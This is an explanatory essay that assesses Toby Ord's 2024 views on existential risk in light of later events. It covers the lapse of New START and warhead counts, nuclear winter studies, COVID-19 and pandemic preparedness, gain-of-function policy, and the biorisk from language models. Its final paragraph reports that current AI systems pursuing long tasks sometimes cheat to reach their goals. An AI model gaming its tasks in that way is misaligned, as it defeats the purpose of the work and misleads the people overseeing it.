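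Russia has also fired Oreshnik missiles with conventional warheads at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026. The Oreshnik can also carry nuclear warheads, and a government that detects a launch may be unable to tell which kind is coming. Matt Korda, one of the researchers behind SIPRI's count, adds that leaders of increasingly authoritarian states may not get accurate information in a crisis.

Artificial intelligence could add to the confusion, although nobody outside the governments concerned knows how far they have built it into their nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda (2026) assume in *World nuclear forces* that AI is still used mainly for support tasks such as maintenance and training, and that it plays little part in targeting or launch decisions.

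### What happened to New START

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with an option for five more. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning long-range weapons ready for use, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It also capped each side's launchers at 800, including those not deployed, so that neither could keep a large reserve and expand quickly.

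In early 2021 Biden and Putin extended the treaty by using its five-year option, which is why nobody could extend it again. Ord inaccurately said that the incoming Biden administration "re-signed" it. He also said that President Donald Trump had intended to let it lapse in his first term. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* differs slightly, saying that in late 2020 Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted new inspections and a freeze on warheads, and that Russia refused.

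By the time of Ord's talk, New START was already working badly. Inspectors had stopped their visits in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Russia and the US then stopped exchanging data. But both seem to have kept roughly to the treaty's limits. The US State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times.

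When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia lost a legal cap on their strategic weapons that both had more or less respected. Most of the openness that came with the treaty had ended years earlier. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits these weapons.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said the idea sounded good, but the treaty expired without an American response (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Hours later Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new, modernised one, according to DW (2026). The following week Russia said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did, Wolf (2026) reported for Fox News.

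There were some signs of progress. The United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level link between their armed forces, suspended since 2021, and the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for quick arms talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026).

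The United States, China and Russia disagree about who should take part in nuclear arms talks. The United States wants China in any new treaty, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Russia says that a new agreement must take account of the British and French arsenals, and it no longer wants to discuss nuclear weapons separately from its wider quarrel with the United States. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it is also unclear what the United States would give up in return for Chinese limits.

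Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals.

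Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, an American campaign and research group, was unimpressed. In the group's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, said the same thing about nuclear war in 2022 and went further on disarmament. The five have also held a formal dialogue since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control. By December 2026 the United States had still not begun negotiations with Russia or China.

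A conditional Russian promise, a restored link between the two militaries and a plan to hold talks have therefore replaced New START. The link may be more valuable than it looks, because officers who can reach each other can correct a mistake before it leads to war. None of the three lets either side check how many warheads the other has deployed.

### The loss of the MacArthur Foundation's money

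Ord said that the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had been providing about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would wind down this funding. If the 45% figure is right and nobody replaced the money, the field lost almost half its funding, which roughly matches Ord's later remark that the people working on these risks had seen their funding halve. He did not break down the 45% figure, but it presumably refers to private grants, because governments also pay for a great deal of arms control work.

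Some of the field has survived. The Federation of American Scientists lists the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Ploughshares and two smaller foundations among the current supporters of its nuclear project. One of its researchers recently helped design a way to monitor missiles and bombers by satellite, under a treaty between countries that would not admit each other's inspectors. Governments could adopt an idea like this if their relations improved.

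The Federation also reports funding cuts at the State Department, the US nuclear agency's nonproliferation office, and the office that coordinates American intelligence. These cuts may matter more, because a government needs its own experts to negotiate a treaty and check that the other side complies.

Ord credits private groups with helping to persuade the American government to create New START. That is a good reason to regret the loss, but the loss should add little to an estimate that already accounts for the treaty's expiry. Having fewer experts makes a new treaty less likely, and the lack of a treaty makes an arms race more likely, so counting each as a separate increase in risk would count much of the same danger twice. The main obstacle to a new treaty in 2026 has been what the three governments want, and more grants to researchers would have done little to change that.

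### Have the arsenals grown?

Ord showed his audience the long fall in warhead numbers since 1986 and said he now thought an increase was the most likely outcome. Whether the increase has begun depends on which warheads are counted. A country's military stockpile consists of all the warheads it could use, deployed or in storage. Its total inventory also includes retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled.

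The table gives SIPRI's estimates of military stockpiles. The 2024 figures are from the month before Ord's talk and appear in *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2*, by the PIR Center, a Russian research group. Most of the country figures for 2026 come from LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the SIPRI data. The American figure for 2026 is the world total minus the other countries' stockpiles.

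| | Stockpile, January 2024 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Change | Deployed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,380 | 4,400 | +20 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,708 | 3,700 | −8 | 1,770 |
| China | 500 | 620 | +120 | 34 |
| World | 9,585 | 9,745 | +160 | 4,012 |

The deployed figures are higher than New START's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

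The number of usable warheads has risen by 1.7% in two years, and China accounts for three-quarters of the increase. Over the same period, the world's total inventory fell from 12,405 to 12,187 because Russia and the United States are still dismantling old weapons faster than countries are adding new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years.

These are estimates, and the change is small compared with the uncertainty. The American admiral in charge of nuclear forces put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads in March 2026, but Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is more accurate. That difference of 200 exceeds the estimated global increase since 2024. They attribute most of the past year's rise of about 100 deployed warheads to a reassessment of Russian forces and to newly estimated Chinese and Indian deployments. Some of the Russian part is a correction to the count,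 though LB.ua presents it as a military build-up.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) agrees with SIPRI about the totals, but this is weak confirmation because Kristensen and Korda work on both estimates. Since New START ended, they have also lacked the official figures they once checked their estimates against.

A much faster increase is possible. The United States and Russia both have spare warheads in storage and missiles that can carry more than they do now. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, and add 400 to 500 to its submarines without limiting its war planners' flexibility too much. Russia could add around 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Both could load hundreds more onto bombers within days or weeks. If both countries did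 everything possible, their deployed forces could nearly double, though the Federation considers this highly unlikely.

Loading stored warheads onto missiles would leave the stockpile the same size. It would still make a war worse, since warheads in a depot might never be fired. It could also make war more likely by alarming the other side.

Building new weapons is slower, and both countries are struggling with it. The next American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost estimate. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. The Russian programme also has to compete with the war in Ukraine for money and factories.

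China is expanding its nuclear arsenal fastest. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the US Defense Department thinks it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now. Its growth may matter most for how the United States reacts, since supporters of a larger US arsenal cite it to make their case. France has also ordered an increase, and Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260.

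### Would larger arsenals make a war more likely to end humanity's future?

Ord said he had not rated nuclear risk higher in 2020 partly because, with the arsenals of the time, there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. In 2024 he argued that this was less reassuring because the arsenals were going to rise, "perhaps a long way". Some critics think even his 2020 rating was far too high.

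Blast and radiation would kill enormous numbers of people, but mostly in and around the countries under attack. The main threat to everyone else is nuclear winter. Warheads set cities on fire, and the separate fires can merge into a firestorm. Burning buildings, fuel and plastics give off soot. If the column of hot air above the fire is strong enough, it carries the soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise higher. They spread around the world and block sunlight for years, so temperatures and rainfall drop, frosts come in the growing season, and harvests fail.

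In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007), Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov modelled the effect of 150 million tonnes of soot on the climate. In their model, the planet cooled by 7 to 8°C for several years, which is more than the difference between the last ice age and the recent past. After ten years it was still about 4°C colder.

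Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated how this would affect the food supply in a 2022 paper in the journal *Nature Food*. In their worst case, about 4,400 warheads explode in a war between the United States and Russia and produce the same 150 million tonnes of soot. World calorie production falls by about 90% within three to four years, and more than five billion people die. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but more than a billion people would survive. Australia and New Zealand fare best, which fits Ord's view about where survivors would be.

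The chain depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which researchers disagree about. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan in which each side used 50 small weapons. Earlier studies had assumed that such a war would put about five million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere. Reisner's team found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove, and that the world would cool very little.

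Robock and two colleagues replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn and stopped the simulation too soon. The Los Alamos group stood by its result. A 2020 study at another American weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, found that the answer depended heavily on how much fuel was on the ground. Dense city centres could send far more soot upwards than suburbs.

Real fires provide mixed evidence about nuclear winter. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima started a firestorm, but the one dropped on Nagasaki did not. Smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait in 1991 stayed low, but smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere and rose further as the sun heated it. These fires are better evidence for the later steps in the nuclear winter argument, about how smoke rises, than for any particular estimate of how much soot a burning city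 would produce.

More warheads would probably not produce proportionally more soot. The scenario with 4,400 explosions already uses more warheads than all countries have deployed today, and it burns the biggest cities first. Additional warheads would fall on smaller towns with less to burn, on places already in ruins, or on missile silos in open country. Cooling doesn't rise in proportion to soot either. When Robock and colleagues cut the soot from 150 to 50 million tonnes, the cooling fell by only about half.

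A little extra cooling might also add more to existential risk than the much greater cooling before it. If harvests have already fallen by 90%, the remaining 10% may decide whether anyone can keep a functioning society going, and Ord's estimate depends on people surviving in a few favourable places. Paul Ehrlich, Carl Sagan and colleagues wrote in 1983, when arsenals were near their peak, that they could not exclude human extinction. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and doubling today's total would bring it back to roughly a third of that number.

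It is therefore reasonable to think that a large build-up would raise the severity factor, but it is hard to say whether by more or less than the increase in warheads. That build-up has not happened yet. The number of warheads has grown by 1.7% since Ord's talk, and if severity rose in proportion, a severity of 1% would become 1.017%.

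## What did Ord conclude from COVID-19 about pandemics that could end humanity's future?

COVID-19 gave Ord reasons both to raise and to lower his estimate of the risk from pandemics. Governments and health agencies did worse than he had expected, but scientists produced vaccines much faster. He also described two defences that excited him and a danger from AI that had barely existed when he wrote the book. A mixed verdict was fair in February 2024 and still is. Since then, the United States has banned federal funding for the most dangerous laboratory work, which addresses one of his complaints, but it has also cut vaccine research and left the World Health Organization (WHO).

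COVID-19 is weak evidence about existential risk. Ord says it may have killed more than 25 million people, about 0.3% of humanity, but was not an existential risk. He had estimated the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from natural ones at 1 in 10,000. If COVID-19 had persuaded him to multiply the natural figure by ten, the combined risk would have risen only from 3.34% to 3.43%. But the world would face an engineered pandemic with much the same agencies, vaccines and public goodwill, so how well they worked in 2020 also matters for the engineered estimate.

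### How long did people cooperate?

In *The Precipice*, Ord argued that a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid visibly on course for the Earth, would unite people against it. In 2024 he said that COVID-19 had united people only at first, and that the response then split along the usual national and political lines. He concluded that a crisis brings a few months of unity, which governments need to use well.

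American death records show how much the split mattered. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) matched deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations and counted excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal times. Once every adult could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

It is less clear whether people would divide in the same way over a far deadlier disease. COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, and most of those who died were old, so people could reasonably disagree about how much disruption to accept. They would have less reason to disagree about a disease that killed half the people it infected. Such a disease could also frighten workers away from power stations, water plants and food deliveries, which COVID-19 never did on a large scale.

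The WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also disappointed Ord, who had held both in very high regard. Both made errors that support his judgment. The CDC sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, which delayed American testing for weeks. The WHO told the public in March 2020 that the virus was not airborne, and did not clearly say that it was until 2021.

Ord mentioned one explanation he had heard, that health agencies had the right skills a generation ago and lost them through lack of use. The agencies might have failed in 2020 even with their old skills, because COVID-19 was harder to contain than SARS, the coronavirus disease they stopped within months in 2003. That success seems to fit the explanation, but SARS patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill, so isolating the sick was enough. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they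 had symptoms.

Ord's 2020 figures already assumed a fairly good response, so the failures during COVID-19 are a reason to raise his estimates. The pandemic exposed weaknesses that already existed, so a higher estimate would reflect new evidence rather than an increase in the risk itself.

### Did the warning bring more money?

Ord called COVID-19 a warning shot. Everyone can now imagine a disaster that would upend daily life across the world for years, which hardly anyone could do in 2019. Biosecurity specialists expected governments to panic, overspend for a while and then lose interest. They planned to make sure the money covered many kinds of pandemic and to keep it from being diverted once memories faded. In Ord's view, the panic never came. He called spending on future pandemics disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States.

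He gave no figures, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether anyone had compared spending before and after the pandemic. American budget requests support his claim. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, and the next year it asked for $88 billion over five. Congress approved neither plan. In 2023 the government put $5 billion into Project NextGen, but that was for better coronavirus vaccines and treatments, whereas the specialists had wanted to look beyond a repeat of COVID-19.

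Other countries did not make up the difference. The WHO and the World Bank estimated that properly preparing the world for pandemics would take another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022 to help poorer countries, raised about $2 billion in its first round. In 2025, Britain promised £1 billion for a national biosecurity centre, though the centre works mainly on animal diseases.

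The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but put off the hardest part, the rules for sharing samples of new pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. The United States took no part and left the WHO in January 2026. Ord had counted on near misses to frighten people into action, so the weak reaction to COVID-19 should have lowered his confidence.

### How fast can the world make a vaccine?

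For Ord, the best news was vaccine development. He said that developing a vaccine had typically taken decades, with a record of ten years, and that experts had expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years. Instead, several quite different vaccines were ready within a year. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. That vaccine was one of the first to use messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's own cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus.

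A forum commenter objected that the vaccine for the 1957 influenza pandemic had taken about six months. Ord replied that he meant diseases with no earlier vaccine, and that in 1957 manufacturers adapted an existing influenza vaccine. The distinction is sound, but his figure of ten years for the record is still too long. The vaccine usually cited as the record is the one for mumps, which American regulators licensed in 1967, about four years after Maurice Hilleman collected the virus from his daughter.

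Another commenter thought the vaccine had really been developed even faster, because Moderna had it within two days of the genome's publication and regulators chose to wait. Others pointed out that Moderna had only a computer design at that stage. It shipped its first trial doses in late February, and there was very little capacity to make more. Nobody knew yet which of the many candidates would work.

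To see why speed matters so much, suppose that a new disease has infected 1,000 people, that cases double every four days, and that nothing slows it down:

time to reach everyone = doubling time × log₂(world population / people infected so far)

With eight billion people, this is 4 × 22.9, or about 92 days. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, so the spread would take longer, but a vaccine that takes 326 days would still come too late for most people. If distancing and other measures stretched the doubling time to 16 days, the same spread would take about a year. Ord meant this when he said that other measures gain time until the vaccine arrives, and that a faster vaccine makes it easier to survive that long.

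The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development in 2020 may be hard to repeat against an engineered pathogen. Researchers had already studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which part of the virus to target. Governments paid for factories before the trials had finished, and the disease was so common that the trials produced results quickly. Scientists have been trying to develop an HIV vaccine for four decades without success.

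The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants to cut the time it takes to develop a vaccine to 100 days, and the G7 countries endorsed that goal in 2021. But in August 2025 the United States health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The world still has the knowledge it gained in 2020, so it can probably make a vaccine faster than Ord believed when he wrote the book, though it is less prepared than it could have been.

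### Did the virus come from a laboratory?

Ord said that a laboratory escape had "very plausibly" caused COVID-19 and that credible investigations were about evenly split on the question. He was surprised that people cared so little about this possibility. He would have expected the trial of the century if someone at an American laboratory might have been responsible for millions of deaths.

Two commenters questioned Ord's phrase "evenly split". One had the impression that a public debate organised by Rootclaim, a group that argued for a laboratory origin, had convinced many people that the virus had not come from a laboratory. The other called the phrase "a bit of a stretch" and thought that, among people who had studied the question, a laboratory leak was by then a minority view, though still a plausible one. Ord replied that he had given the talk before the debate and had not followed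 its effects. He said he had been thinking of the American intelligence agencies and the range of opinion among credible people who had looked into the question in detail.

Scientific opinion leans towards an animal origin. In June 2025 a panel of independent experts reported to the WHO (2025) that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had jumped to humans from bats, either directly or through another animal. The panel could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Twenty-three of the 27 original panel members later explained their reasoning in *Nature*. They cautioned that no one can be certain when, where or how the virus reached people until more data arrive, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

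China could probably settle much of this. The WHO asked it for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about the city's laboratories and their safety. China has shared none of these with the WHO or the panel.

The intelligence agencies have moved slightly the other way. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory leak was the more likely origin. Its analysts had only reviewed existing information, according to an NBC News report relayed in ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025). According to a memo from the same month, quoted in Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, the FBI (moderate confidence) and the Energy Department (low confidence) also favoured a leak, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured natural contact with an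 animal. Hart supports the laboratory theory but quotes the memo's wording on both sides.

Politicians have sounded much surer than the analysts. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released more documents and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of lying to Congress. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) notes that the agencies still have no definitive conclusion.

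Whether research caused COVID-19 matters less to an estimate of existential risk than the argument over it might suggest, because COVID-19 would not be the only pandemic started by research. An influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s came back almost unchanged in 1977, and most specialists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If research certainly caused the 1977 pandemic and caused COVID-19 with probability p, the expected number of such pandemics since 1977 is 1 + p. Even a large change in p, from 50% to 20%, lowers that number from 1.5 to 1.2, which reduces the estimated rate by a fifth.

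An escape would also not mean that anyone had engineered the virus. Scientists collect viruses from wild bats, and an unaltered one could infect a laboratory worker. The chair of the WHO panel said that deliberate manipulation was "largely unsupported", according to Health Policy Watch. Proof of a leak would show that laboratories can cause worldwide disasters, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can make something deadly enough to end humanity's future.

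### What has happened to gain-of-function research?

Ord complained that gain-of-function research was continuing "more or less as it did before", and said it was one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most when he was writing the book. That is stronger than his position in 2020, when he attributed rather little of the danger to it.

A commenter attributed the lack of action to the public's reliance on experts to judge whether their own research is safe, when those experts have careers, reputations and friendships to protect. The commenter also pointed out that the United States had imposed nothing like its funding pause of 2014 to 2017.

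In May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research by executive order. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, turns the suspension into a permanent system. It bans federal funding for research that aims to make a pathogen more dangerous in certain ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the results could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such a result can go ahead if an independent panel concludes that it falls outside the ban. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, calls the ban the first explicit prohibition.

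One of the most important provisions for existential risk is in a footnote, which extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. These would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists urged against doing so because immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria and natural predators might not eat them.

The ban has large gaps. It covers only research the government pays for, and according to the policy, stopping all such work by American organisations would require new legislation. Institutions that receive federal money must report risky research funded by others, but those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks. Laboratories abroad that take no American money can carry on. Researchers also classify their own proposals first, which leaves some of the commenter's conflict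 of interest in place, although they do so under penalty of law and the review panel may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared free of such research each year.

In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the policy's broad definitions will hamper work on infectious diseases and future outbreaks. One of the society's officers would prefer investment in safe facilities and training. The policy exempts essential medical products and countermeasures, but basic research on how viruses change could be useful long before it leads to a product.

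The timetable is a little confusing. CIDRAP gives mid-November 2026 for implementation, which matches the policy's 120-day deadline for listing foreign organisations of concern. Government agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until that guidance and the review system are in place.

NIH (2026) has separately proposed extending its laboratory safety rules, which now cover genetically modified material, to all biological hazards. This change would be more relevant than the gain-of-function ban to the escape of an unaltered bat virus.

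Ord's complaint was accurate when he made it, but it is now out of date for the United States. This change should lower his estimate only a little, because the weapons programmes and apocalyptic groups that worried him most do not rely on American research grants.

### Could sequencing detect an unknown pathogen?

An ordinary test for a virus looks for one known stretch of genetic code, so it cannot find a disease that nobody has thought to test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample and compares them with databases of known organisms. A doctor could use it on a patient with a mysterious illness, and public health agencies could use it on sewage or on the air from an airport's ventilation system.

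Sewage contains an enormous number of microbes, many of them new to science, so novelty alone is a poor alarm. Ord described a better one, a new sequence whose share of the sample keeps growing exponentially. The number of its fragments that a laboratory can expect to find is:

fragments found = fragments read × share that comes from the pathogen

Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a week, and a new virus accounts for one in a billion of them and doubles every week. The laboratory would expect to find 1 fragment, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, while most harmless microbes stayed roughly level. It could notice this growth before anyone felt ill, which would be especially valuable for a disease with a long symptom-free phase. But earlier warning is expensive, because reading twice as many fragments brings the same signal forward by only one doubling, in this case a week.

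Ord said that if China had had metagenomic sequencing in 2019, it would have known that it faced a new relative of SARS and would probably have acted quickly. A commenter pointed out that Chinese scientists had used the technology to find the new coronavirus in a sample from a Wuhan market worker, who was admitted to hospital on 26 December 2019. Ord called this "a very useful correction". He was puzzled that the discovery had not led to a stronger response, but could not tell how soon the scientists had analysed the sample.

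Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai received a sample on 3 January 2020, sequenced the virus's genome within two days and alerted the authorities. By then Chinese health officials had told laboratories not to publish findings about the outbreak without permission. The government did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The sequencing worked, but officials held back the warning, which weakens Ord's example. Officials would find it harder to suppress results from many independent laboratories in different countries.

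Deployment is still patchy. The CDC collects wastewater from aircraft and nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at several American airports, but mostly looks for known diseases. SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, sequences sewage from several cities to look for unknown ones. In London, Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals use metagenomic tests on patients with severe lung infections, and in 2024 the National Health Service announced it would expand the approach to more hospitals. No country yet has a system that would reliably catch a new pathogen early wherever it appeared.

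### How much would cleaner air help?

Ord says epidemiologists underestimated how readily diseases spread through the air. He hopes that clean air could do for this century what clean water did for the nineteenth. He noticed that passengers rarely caught COVID-19 on planes, even from someone sitting nearby. Airliners replace their cabin air many times an hour and pass the recirculated part through filters fine enough to trap the particles that carry viruses.

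A standard formula, the Wells–Riley equation, estimates the chance that someone sharing a room with infectious people catches their disease:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−I × q × p × t / Q)

Here I is the number of infectious people, q is how many infectious doses each gives off per hour, p is how much air a person breathes per hour, t is the time in hours, and Q is the supply of clean air per hour. Suppose one person giving off 50 doses an hour spends an eight-hour day in a 200-cubic-metre office, where everyone breathes half a cubic metre an hour. Each colleague has a 63% chance of infection if clean air replaces the room's air once an hour, and a 15% chance if it does so six times an hour. Only q depends on which microbe is in the air, so the same equipment helps against an unknown one.

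Germicidal ultraviolet light has a similar effect without moving more air, because it disables microbes while they float. Hospitals have long used one kind near the ceiling, away from people, because it can burn skin and eyes. The newer kind that interests Ord, far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength. The dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears on the eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells, but microbes are too small to have this protection. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber and found they cut airborne bacteria by about 98%. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms that use them need decent ventilation.

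Results in ordinary buildings are less impressive. A randomised trial published in 2025 tested conventional ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes. Its main comparison found no clear drop in respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis found a modest drop. People also infect each other in places the equipment does not reach.

Homes are the biggest such place. Suppose each infected person normally infects three others, one at home and two in shared buildings, and clean air cuts the infections in shared buildings by the same proportion as in the office example. Each person would then infect about 1.5 others. The epidemic would still grow, but the fifth round of infection from a single case would produce about eight new cases instead of 243. The disease in the earlier example, which reached the whole world in 92 days, would take about 250 days.

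Ord likes these technologies because they work against both natural and engineered pathogens, require little effort from the public and reduce everyday colds and flu. Research on them would also give an attacker almost no help. Those are good reasons to install them, but few building owners have. In 2023 ASHRAE, the professional society that writes American ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, but it is voluntary unless a local authority adopts it. When a commenter asked for data on filter sales or new ventilation systems, nobody in the discussion offered any. The benefit so far is mostly a better option for the future. That should lower someone's estimate of risk only to the extent that they expect governments and building owners to use it.

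### Do language models put biological weapons within more people's reach?

Ord thought biology had gained more from AI than any other science. His example was AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind that predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins. Biologists had previously worked out about 50,000. He saw no direct effect on existential risk from AlphaFold, but faster progress in biology leaves less time to foresee and prepare for new dangers.

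He was more worried about language models such as ChatGPT. New methods in biology already spread from the best laboratories to people with less skill and simpler equipment. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as the number who could do so grows, so does the chance that it includes someone who would. If each capable person has the same small, independent chance m of trying, then:

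chance that at least one tries = 1 − (1 − m)^N

N is the number of capable people. With an invented value for m of one in a million, the results are:

| People able to do it | Chance that at least one tries |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

The formula probably oversimplifies by treating ability and motive as unrelated. Years of scientific training may keep some of the people most likely to attack everyone from gaining the ability to do so, and an AI system that replaced the training would remove that obstacle. However, the task also requires practical laboratory skills, which are hard to learn from text.

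*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Their tasks stood in for some of the skills needed to work with viruses. In the language model group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet-only group. The trial therefore found no sign of a benefit on its main measure, but with so few people completing the set, it could have missed a real one. The language model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling.

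The trial is the best evidence on novices, and it counts against the most alarming claims about mid-2025 models. It cannot establish what later models do, and it provides little evidence about people who already have training. Those people may matter more to Ord's estimate, because a pathogen that could end humanity's future would probably have to be worse than anything in nature.

Experts expect some increase in danger. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 specialists about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Most of the specialists did not expect that before 2030, but further testing suggested that a model had already done it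 in April 2025. As the trial shows, a high score on a written test is weaker evidence of ability than success in a laboratory. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far from existential, so a fivefold rise in that risk does not imply a fivefold rise in Ord's 1 in 30 estimate.

AI companies have become steadily more cautious in classifying their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That threshold is closer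 to Ord's concern. These are the companies' own judgements about products they want to sell, but their commercial interest would be to understate the danger.

Ord said that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the abilities that could help attackers from future systems. Developers have mostly left the knowledge in place and trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, with separate filters to catch them. These safeguards are much less effective for a model that anyone can download and modify than for one that people can reach only through the company's servers.

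The new American policy does not restrict purely computational biology unless it involves foreign organisations of concern. It sets up a group to monitor AI in the field, and Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with cutting off funding. Governments can also act when a design is turned into a physical object. Most people who want synthetic DNA order it from specialist companies, many of which already check orders against lists of dangerous organisms. The forecasters thought that compulsory screening, together with safeguards on AI models, could bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to 0.4%.

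A stricter American DNA screening standard was due on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that companies would have to look for sequences with a dangerous function, even if they do not resemble anything on a list. That is the right kind of check for pathogens nobody has seen before, but it is much harder to carry out, and by 2 October the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do it.

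## How did the shift from game-playing agents to language models change Ord's view of AI risk?

When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the most advanced AI systems were agents that had taught themselves to win games. By February 2024 language models had overtaken them, and he thought the change had "quite mixed effects" on existential risk. Some of the good effects have since reversed. Developers have returned to training by trial and reward, and their systems now work towards goals over long tasks and sometimes cheat to reach them. The systems' abilities in mathematics and programming also haven't levelled off near those of humans, as he thought they might. Language models still know a great deal about human values, and people can still read much of their reasoning, though neither advantage is certain to last.

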